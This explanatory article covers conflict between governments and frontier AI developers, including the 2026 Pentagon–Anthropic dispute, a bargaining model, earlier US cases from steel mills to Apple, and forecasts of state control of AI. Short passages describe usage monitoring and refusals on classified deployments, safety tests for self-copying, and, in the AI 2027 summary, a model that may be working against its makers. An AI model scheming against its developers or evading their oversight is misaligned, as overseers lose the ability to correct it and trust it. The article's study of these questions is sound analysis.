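# Conflict between governments and frontier AI developers: escalation, leverage and state control of models

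## What a government and an AI developer can do to each other

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments buy these companies' models for office work, intelligence analysis and military planning, and they also write and enforce the rules the companies must follow. Conflict arises when the two sides disagree about what a customer may do with a model, who may have it, or whether the company may release it. The sharpest conflict so far came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Department of War, in the Trump administration's usage) and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

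Each side has levers, which are actions it can take to harm the other or withhold a benefit. They take anywhere from hours to years to work, and a few that seem powerful have little legal basis.

### What each side holds

A developer's main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer also owns or rents the data centers where it trains its models, and it employs researchers who know how to build the next version, which is knowledge the weights don't contain.

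With these assets, a developer can decline a contract, refuse a class of customers, stop supplying new versions or withdraw a model from sale. These actions cost money. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer can also sue or take its case to the public.

A supplier can influence a military customer's choices without intending to apply pressure. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists five ways. The supplier can write refusals into the model or its terms of service; change the model version; suspend, narrow or reprice access; or withhold information an auditor would need. The fifth is that users' habits shift over time toward what the model will readily do. The paper's argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment, and several of these mechanisms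 matter much less when the customer runs its own copy of the model.

The government's most obvious leverage over an AI developer is its purchasing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An agency can also withhold the approvals a supplier needs for secret work. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. An agency can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that the supplier endangers government systems. The designation bars the supplier's products from specified government work, including work that contractors do. The government can also compel supply, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give priority to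 orders for national defense.

Governments also have powers beyond procurement. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends a specified technology abroad, and US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even within the country (a "deemed export"). For a laboratory with many foreign researchers, such a rule can stop work at home as well as sales overseas. Officials can classify work that they pay for, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 they can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Training also requires land and electricity on an industrial scale, and public bodies grant many of the permits. In the United States, states, counties and utility regulators make many of these decisions, so the federal government has only partial control over them. Refusing a permit delays a future model but does not affect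 the current one.

The government can sue or prosecute a developer, and the developer can ask a judge to block an agency's actions. The government's most damaging measures are often the least likely to survive a court challenge. Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, so a refusal to buy is nearly safe from challenge. Barring military contractors from doing any business with the developer would do far more damage, but the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized such an order.

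### How a developer restricts use

A usage restriction is a limit that a developer sets on what customers may do with its model. Developers can impose one in four ways, and some work much better than others once the model runs on a government's classified network, cut off from the developer.

A developer's simplest way to limit how a government uses its model is a contract that binds the customer to a usage policy. In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Governments that dislike such restrictions ask for "any lawful use" terms, which let them use the model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's policy.

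A developer can also train the model to decline certain requests, which builds the refusal into the weights. Filters are separate software that checks requests and answers and can block them. A company that hosts its own model controls updates. It can replace the model, change its behavior or switch it off, and the change affects every customer at once.

Most of this does not apply on the classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security users, relying largely on Anthropic's own unrebutted evidence. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The deployed model is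 static, so to change anything Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no "kill switch", Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The government later abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with the model after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

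The contract is therefore only a promise, since a developer that cannot see the prompts will seldom learn of a breach. The developer can still withhold the next model, which is a weaker form of control over updates. Withholding a model takes effect slowly, but it gives the developer considerable leverage while each generation of models quickly outclasses the one before.

Trained refusals survive a transfer of the weights because they are encoded in them. How much they restricted the Pentagon in practice is less clear. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the long "constitution" in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended values does not govern its military models, and concludes that the real limits there were contractual. But a federal appeals court majority in Washington wrote that "[b]ecause Anthropic was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions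 through model training," the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system might fail to act when needed (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The two views can be reconciled, because Abiri is describing the limits in the dispute of early 2026, while the judges were considering what a supplier could build into the next model. Testing before deployment only partly addresses the judges' concern, since testers find only the refusals they think to provoke.

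Restrictions trained into a model best survive the move to a classified network, but they also give the government legal grounds to exclude the developer. The same court held that building restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" a product under a 2018 supply chain law, even without proof of bad intent, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic is contesting the ruling.

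### A bargaining test

Whether a developer gives way can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *Y* be what yielding would cost it and *L* the loss the government threatens. Let *q* be the chance that the government carries out the threat, and *s* the chance that the measure then stands up in court. The developer complies when

*Y* < *q* × *s* × *L*

Let *G* be what the government gains in control and precedent by acting, and *C* the harm it suffers from losing the product. The government carries out the threat when *G* > *C*. The two conditions are linked because a developer that knows roughly how *G* compares with *C* can estimate *q*. A threat is credible when the other side believes it because carrying it out would be lawful and would bring the threatening side more gain than harm.

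In a hypothetical case, a ministry tells a developer to drop a usage restriction or face a ban on all business connected with government. Yielding would cost the developer $400 million, counting the staff who would leave, the private customers who would object and the value its owners place on the restriction. The ban would cost it $3 billion, and its lawyers think the ban has an even chance of surviving in court. The ministry values the control and the precedent at $500 million. At first the ministry has no other model on its secure systems, so losing the developer's product would cost it $900 million. That cost drops to $200 million when a rival wins clearance and offers a substitute.

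| In millions of dollars | No substitute | Rival offers a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's gain from acting (*G*) | 500 | 500 |
| Ministry's cost of losing the product (*C*) | 900 | 200 |
| Ministry's net result from acting | −400 | +300 |
| Chance of a ban, as the developer sees it (*q*) | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the ban stands up in court (*s*) | 50% | 50% |
| Developer's expected loss from refusing | 150 | 1,200 |
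| Developer's cost of yielding (*Y*) | 400 | 400 |
| Developer's choice | Refuse | Comply |

Only *C* changed from outside, and the developer revised its estimate of *q* in response. With no substitute, the ministry would hurt itself by acting, and the remaining 10% allows for anger or miscalculation. Leverage is what the other side loses by refusing minus what it loses by agreeing. The ministry's leverage rose from minus $250 million to plus $800 million, even though the developer's product, finances and principles stayed the same.

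The court's role matters as much. Even with the rival in place, the developer should refuse if it thinks the ban has less than a one in six chance of surviving in court. This assumes that a ban costs nothing until a judge rules on it. If frightened customers would take away $600 million of business before the ruling, an 80% chance of that loss comes to $480 million. That is more than the cost of yielding, so the developer would give in even if it were certain to defeat the ban in court.

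The weak point of the test is *Y*, how bad the company considers yielding to be. A company that believes a certain use would be catastrophic may set *Y* so high that no plausible ban outweighs it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company believes this or only says so.

### Why the two sides sometimes fight anyway

The rival in the example improved the ministry's outside option, which is what a party can fall back on if there is no agreement. In its 2026 complaint against the government, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. If that was right, the Pentagon had a poor outside option at the time. Governments can improve theirs in advance. Wei and Shu recommend treating every model as a replaceable part of a system that the state owns, so that the mission can continue if a supplier leaves. In the test's terms, this means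 spending money to lower *C*. A developer's outside option is its other customers.

If both sides can do this arithmetic, an open break is puzzling, because a deal would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon asked why this happens between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can split $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum, which makes fighting worth $30 to each. Both players do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, and such splits exist because fighting costs money. But if each is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. A government and a developer that each expect to win in court are in the same position.

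Fearon argues that sharing information may not settle a dispute, because each side has a reason to misstate what it privately knows. A ministry will not admit how badly it needs a model, and a developer may exaggerate how many of its researchers would quit. He also points to commitment problems, where a deal fails because one side would later have an incentive to break it. Powell (2006) adds disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. A usage restriction can be one of these, because a developer that drops it this year has a harder time defending the next one, and the ministry cannot easily promise never to ask again.

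Bargainers can also constrain an opponent by binding themselves, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows of the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. A public declaration can also bind the speaker by putting their reputation at stake, provided that the audience will see both the opening position and the final result. A company binds itself this way when it publishes red lines, and a government does so when a minister sets a deadline on television. If both commit themselves before either hears the other, they are deadlocked. Schelling's solution is to reinterpret a commitment so that one side can concede while plausibly claiming to have kept its word.

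Political scientists call the penalty for backing down publicly an audience cost. In Fearon's model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), this cost grows as a confrontation continues, and the side with the stronger audience is less likely to back down, regardless of the two sides' relative power. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* notes that scholars still argue over whether audiences punish leaders for retreating and how to measure this. A developer's audience includes employees, who can resign, so its audience cost may be easier to see than a head of state's.

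Either side can also link one dispute to another. Schelling observed that a union with many plants to deal with can hold firm at one by pointing to the others, and a developer with many government customers can make the same argument. Linking disputes can also be a way to make threats. In Schelling's example, two countries are bargaining over tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else. The threat works only if the other side's negotiators are free to discuss it. A procurement officer negotiating a usage policy has no export licenses to threaten with, but a president directs both the procurement officer and the licensing office and can bring both into the dispute. The developer's main protection is then whatever the law requires each office to show before it acts.

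## Earlier US attempts to compel technology owners, 1952 to 2018

Long before frontier models existed, US officials pressed private owners to hand over property, keep discoveries secret or build things they did not want to build. Lawyers who argue about AI developers today still reason from a handful of these disputes, the oldest of which concerns steel.

### The steel mills, 1952

The United Steelworkers called a strike against the country's main steel producers for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. Hours before the walkout, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take control of the mills. Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to send the workers back for eighty days, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and it had a reputation as anti-labor.

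Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running their mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. Fifty-five days after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to give it. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that taking property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production was "a job for the Nation’s lawmakers, not for its military authorities," in a passage reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The companies got their mills back, the union struck for 53 days, and the two sides settled on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

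Later courts have leaned less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. He then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," and the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
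3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He has his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter, so a court can uphold him only by holding that Congress may not legislate on it at all.

The government conceded that no statute authorized the steel seizure, which ruled out the first category. Congress had set procedures for seizing plants whose owners refused compulsory government orders, for condemning property and for protecting the general economy. Truman had used none of them, so Jackson put the seizure in the third category.

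The government's best argument was military need. Its lawyers said that Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, and that this gave him the power to secure their steel. Jackson found it alarming that a president might enlarge his control over the country's internal affairs by sending its forces abroad. The lawyers also cited President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, which Jackson had defended as Roosevelt's attorney general. He replied that a judge cannot treat an advocate's press statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself," and that the facts of the 1941 seizure were quite different.

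*Youngstown* protects companies only from seizure without a statute, though people sometimes cite it as protecting them from seizure in general. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions" behind it, so a company in the steelmakers' position today would need to know which statutes the president can cite and how broadly their wording can be read.

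### Cryptography research, 1975 to 1982

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had little domestic competition in cryptography. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA wanted to keep such work secret, but it had no clear legal power over researchers who had made their discoveries without access to classified material.

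In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers and warned that it and its authors might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress the research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

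Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal. Hellman recalls in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that the lawyer also warned him that if he were convicted, the university could neither pay his fine nor go to jail for him. The lawyer advised two graduate students against presenting their papers at a conference that October, because the university might have trouble justifying their legal bills. After talking to their families, the students let Hellman speak in their place while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

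Inventors who applied for patents were more exposed to government orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not tell him how to appeal. Three Seattle engineers received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage, and the government lifted both orders in 1978, Davida's after about two months.

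Inman then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival." He settled for a voluntary system designed by a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency could suggest cuts or delays. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee but was free to ignore the result. The NSA's director would choose two of the committee's members, and the president's science adviser would choose three. The study group had considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from even voluntary review and feared that it would become compulsory.

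By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. This good record was easy to achieve because, as Wallerstein points out, the field had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and a reviewing agency that understood the mathematics. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The system lasted about a decade before the growth of civilian cryptography overwhelmed it. It is the closest precedent for the agency's reported requests to AI developers in 2026.

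The NSA had more success through grant conditions and technical standards than through legislation. When it objected in 1980 to two grant proposals before the National Science Foundation, the foundation funded both, but it required the first researcher to submit any potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to sixty days, a restriction Congress would not enact. The agency also pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that banks would use, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 of the work needed for 64 bits.

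### Encryption exports and code as speech, 1992 to 2003

Federal rules treated encryption as a munition, and companies needed an individual license to sell it abroad. These rules also limited what Americans could buy, without any law on domestic use. Diffie and Landau explain why in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002). The typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Designers had to build security into a product from the start, and a second, stronger version for Americans would have cost more and shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone. Diffie had been at odds with the NSA since the 1970s, so he is not a neutral source, but this account is persuasive.

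In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The Clinton administration then offered Clipper, an exportable telephone encryption system whose keys federal agencies would hold. It became an official standard, but few people bought it.

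Resistance to the export rules came largely from individuals. The government opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, and dropped the case in early 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages. He sued in February 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an arms export license to publish it.

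Bernstein won before a district judge and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one in a federal appeals court. The main issue on appeal was prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone can speak. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) reasoned that programmers read source code and that cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules therefore required a license for speech. They also let officials refuse a license whenever an export might harm national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application reached the president, and barred court review. Fletcher held that these defects made the licensing system unconstitutional.

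The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it also has some practical function. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, writing that most people who export encryption code are supplying a tool and that very few of the recipients want to read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

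Fletcher's opinion is still famous, but it has no force as precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the district judge, who dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

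A more cautious ruling from another appeals court survived. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) wrote for the court that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. Under the ruling, national security can outweigh the interest in free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it.

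Neither opinion settles much about model weights. Fletcher expressly left object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly, out of her ruling because nothing in the case showed that cryptographers used it to communicate. Weights are billions of numbers, closer to object code than to Snuffle's source code. A developer who cited *Bernstein* to resist controls on weights would have to explain what a person learns from reading them.

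Commercial and political pressure ended the export controls. Foreign competitors were catching up, and programmers abroad could add strong encryption to open-source software. The military also wanted to buy secure commercial products. By 1999 a bill to relax the rules had passed five House committees, and the White House announced it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau observe that by giving in, the administration kept the legal power that the bill would have removed.

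### Yahoo's secret case, 2007 to 2008

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct communications companies to help with surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. In November 2007 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to compel the company to comply. The court did so on April 25, 2008, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014).

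Yahoo asked for a pause while it appealed. On May 9, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, government lawyers asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day if the company lost that request and still held out, with the amount doubling each week. At the minimum rate, the total after *n* full weeks comes to

$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

The fines would have totaled $26 million after four weeks and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The judge refused the pause the same day, and by May 14 Yahoo had filed a compliance report. It continued its appeal and lost on August 22, by which time the fines would have passed $50 billion if it had not complied.

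The Justice Department later defended the motion in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, saying it sought penalties only after Yahoo had lost in court and disobeyed the order. That is a fair point, and judges do use fines to enforce their orders. The director of national intelligence had also told the court that terrorists were using Yahoo and that delay could cause great harm (Yost, 2014, *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply*). But when a fine doubles every week, a company can hardly put off complying while it appeals.

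Secrecy made Yahoo's position worse. Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* reports that Yahoo's lawyers never saw some of the government's supporting documents, and that officials originally told them they would have to wait 25 years to discuss the case. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. Yahoo's defeat thus weakened the position of companies that had not been in court. Yahoo's name remained classified until June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

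### Apple and the locked phone, 2016

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but could not get past the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple had already turned over the backups it held on its own servers. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a new version of its operating system that would disable the phone's defenses and let the FBI try passcodes by computer.

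The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers. Government lawyers said that the request concerned one phone, that its owner, Farook's county employer, had consented, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple replied that six to ten engineers would need up to a month to write the tool, and that it would then have to use it again whenever a prosecutor had a locked phone. It also argued that Congress had never given courts such a power and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech.

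Unlike Yahoo, Apple could make its case in public. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter on the day of the order, and other large technology companies filed briefs supporting it. But a Pew Research Center poll that month found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not.

No appeals court ever decided the question, so the dispute left the law largely unchanged. The day before a hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and asked the judge to cancel her order, which left Apple nothing to appeal. In Brooklyn, another magistrate had refused a similar request in a drug case. The government asked a higher judge to overturn that refusal, then dropped the request in April when someone supplied the passcode. As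 in *Bernstein*, it gave up a particular demand before a higher court could rule on its power to make it. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces such disputes back to the early 1990s.

The FBI had a better alternative to Apple's help than it had told the court. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the unit seeking Apple's help had been slow to ask another FBI unit, which knew of a vendor that was most of the way to a solution.

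### Google and Project Maven, 2018

The dispute over Google's work on Project Maven involved no attempt to compel the company. The Pentagon had set up the project in 2017 to identify people and vehicles in drone video with machine learning. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract that was tiny compared with its annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Most employees learned of the work in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned.

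Managers answered that the software was for "non-offensive" uses and only flagged images for human review. The letter's signatories thought that better image analysis would eventually help the military choose targets. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

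### Why some owners gave way

As in the bargaining test, losses that come before a ruling can decide whether an owner complies, even when its legal argument is strong. Yahoo had a serious constitutional claim but gave in within days of the contempt motion because it could not afford to wait for a ruling. The steelmakers could obey and sue at the same time, and they had a final ruling in under two months. Software exporters would have lost foreign sales by defying the rules, which is one reason companies designed around them while a graduate student challenged them.

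Publicity helped those who had it, though Apple's case shows that an owner can hold out without majority public support. Hellman and Davida had sympathetic newspapers, and Apple had industry allies and a chief executive who had publicly staked his reputation on refusing. Yahoo could have none of these because its case was secret. A company that quietly obeys a secret order leaves no court case, so resistance was probably rarer than a list of famous disputes suggests.

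What the government demanded also mattered. Yahoo had to open up communications that already passed through its systems, and a court could check within days whether it had done so. Apple had to create a tool against its own product. That takes skilled people, who may work slowly or resign, and there was much less law on ordering a company to do it. Google depended on its staff in the same way, and this was enough to end a contract without any legal dispute.

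An order to hand over existing weights would be closer to Yahoo's case, while an order that an AI developer remove a refusal it had trained into a model would be closer to Apple's, since the people best able to build the new version work for the developer.

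## What was forecast before the first open conflict, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest models. No developer challenged it in court. Over the next two years, several writers tried to predict how much further the government would go and whether the companies would let it.

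### The reporting order and its repeal

The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts American companies' duties at the time into four groups. Companies had to notify the government before a training run of that size, describe how they protected the model from theft, report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and hand over the results of their safety tests. Those tests looked for dangers such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or copy itself. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that companies never had to run any particular test or report any particular capability.

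For its legal basis, the order relied on a power in the act to survey the country's industrial base, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule under the same power. Developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and so would owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for models in

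10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. Chips in practice run well below their top speed, so a month is more realistic. The rule would therefore have shown officials who could train a reportable model, as well as who planned to.

Critics said Biden had used the wrong law. In a January 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, Ashley Mehra argued that the Defense Production Act deals with supply and production crises, that earlier presidents had used it for those, and that Biden had stretched it into a power to regulate AI. Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar view in *Governing AI R&D*, although they want the government to restrict dangerous models. They describe the act as a way to increase the supply of things the country needs for its defense, whereas a safety rule that holds back a model reduces that supply.

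This objection is much stronger against a licensing system than against the order Biden signed. The act expressly lets the president collect information from companies. Mark and Scher concede that this power might cover reports on large training runs, but say it would not let him block a release.

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. No court had ruled on it by then. The order also had not shown whether developers would obey a burdensome demand, because filing reports was a small burden and they had little to gain from a lawsuit.

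### Aschenbrenner's government project

Most of the forecasts depend on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work, or of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling such systems, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be leading an AGI effort by 2027 or 2028.

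His main reason was espionage. He thought no private company could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence for long, because that would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centers that only a state can provide. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that often advises the US military, had also concluded that companies might not be able to stop a determined state without government help. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

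Aschenbrenner also argued that a chief executive should not command superintelligence, which he expected to be the most powerful military weapon in existence. He doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up. He imagined leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run for three months over ambiguous safety results, just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights.

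He expected Washington to ignore the problem and then act all at once, as it had with Covid in March 2020. He expected the trigger to be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories. He compared the slow start to that of the atomic bomb program. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941.

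Aschenbrenner envisioned an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to a seizure. Developers, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he wrote that the companies would merge, so he evidently expected them to have little choice.

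Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Even if he was right about the timing, the comparison with Covid supports his forecast less than he wanted. In 2020 the government spent trillions of dollars and much of the country shut down within weeks, but nobody had to merge rival companies or persuade their best engineers to work at a secure site. His claim that the government would take charge "one way or another" is also so broad that almost any government response would fit it.

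Later in 2024 the idea gained official support when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure such a program, asserted that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

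### Soft nationalization

A competing forecast from 2024 was called soft nationalization. Its proponents thought a new Manhattan Project was unlikely and expected the government to take control of AI developers piece by piece while leaving them privately owned.

They argued that outright nationalization would be very hard. Several of the companies that owned frontier laboratories were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. Taking it over would set off a huge legal fight, and the country might lose its technical lead. The government could also get most of what it wanted without taking the companies over. It could place permanent inspectors in a laboratory, require security clearances or approve large training runs in advance. It could forbid sales to certain foreigners, classify research, take a seat on the board or buy a share that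 carried a veto over major decisions.

National security would again prompt government intervention, but through a series of concerns rather than a single crisis. In one hypothetical case, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and the US government responds with travel restrictions and government liaisons in the laboratories. In another, Chinese drone swarms in 2029 lead to security clearances, government seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. Full acquisition occurs only in a case set in 2035, when a small biotechnology company discovers how to design extremely lethal viruses.

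Critics replied that legal and financial obstacles would seem much smaller to a government that was truly frightened of superintelligence. Others objected that the term was too broad, since ordinary contracts and routine inspections are hardly nationalization of any kind. Both objections are fair, although the second is mostly about the label. A larger gap is that the forecast barely covers developers' consent. In it, the government can use each lever when it needs to, and the developer has few options besides resisting a complete takeover.

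### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast as a story, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises. The leading developer in the story is a fictional company called OpenBrain. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for the main events, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the story, the Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. The following February, the company shows officials a model nearly as good as the best human hackers, and a member of the government suggests nationalization. Industry advisers tell the president that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," so he only adds security terms to the existing contract. China steals the weights anyway. Military and intelligence staff then join OpenBrain's security team, and by May the contract requires clearances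 for everyone who works on its models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers who might leak lose their jobs or are sidelined.

The government uses the same contract to tighten its control after each new shock. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after intense protests from employees.

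In *AI 2027*, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the "slowdown" ending, the president carries out a version of this plan, shutting down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American developers and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The developers' leaders agree in return for concessions, including a place in the combined project.

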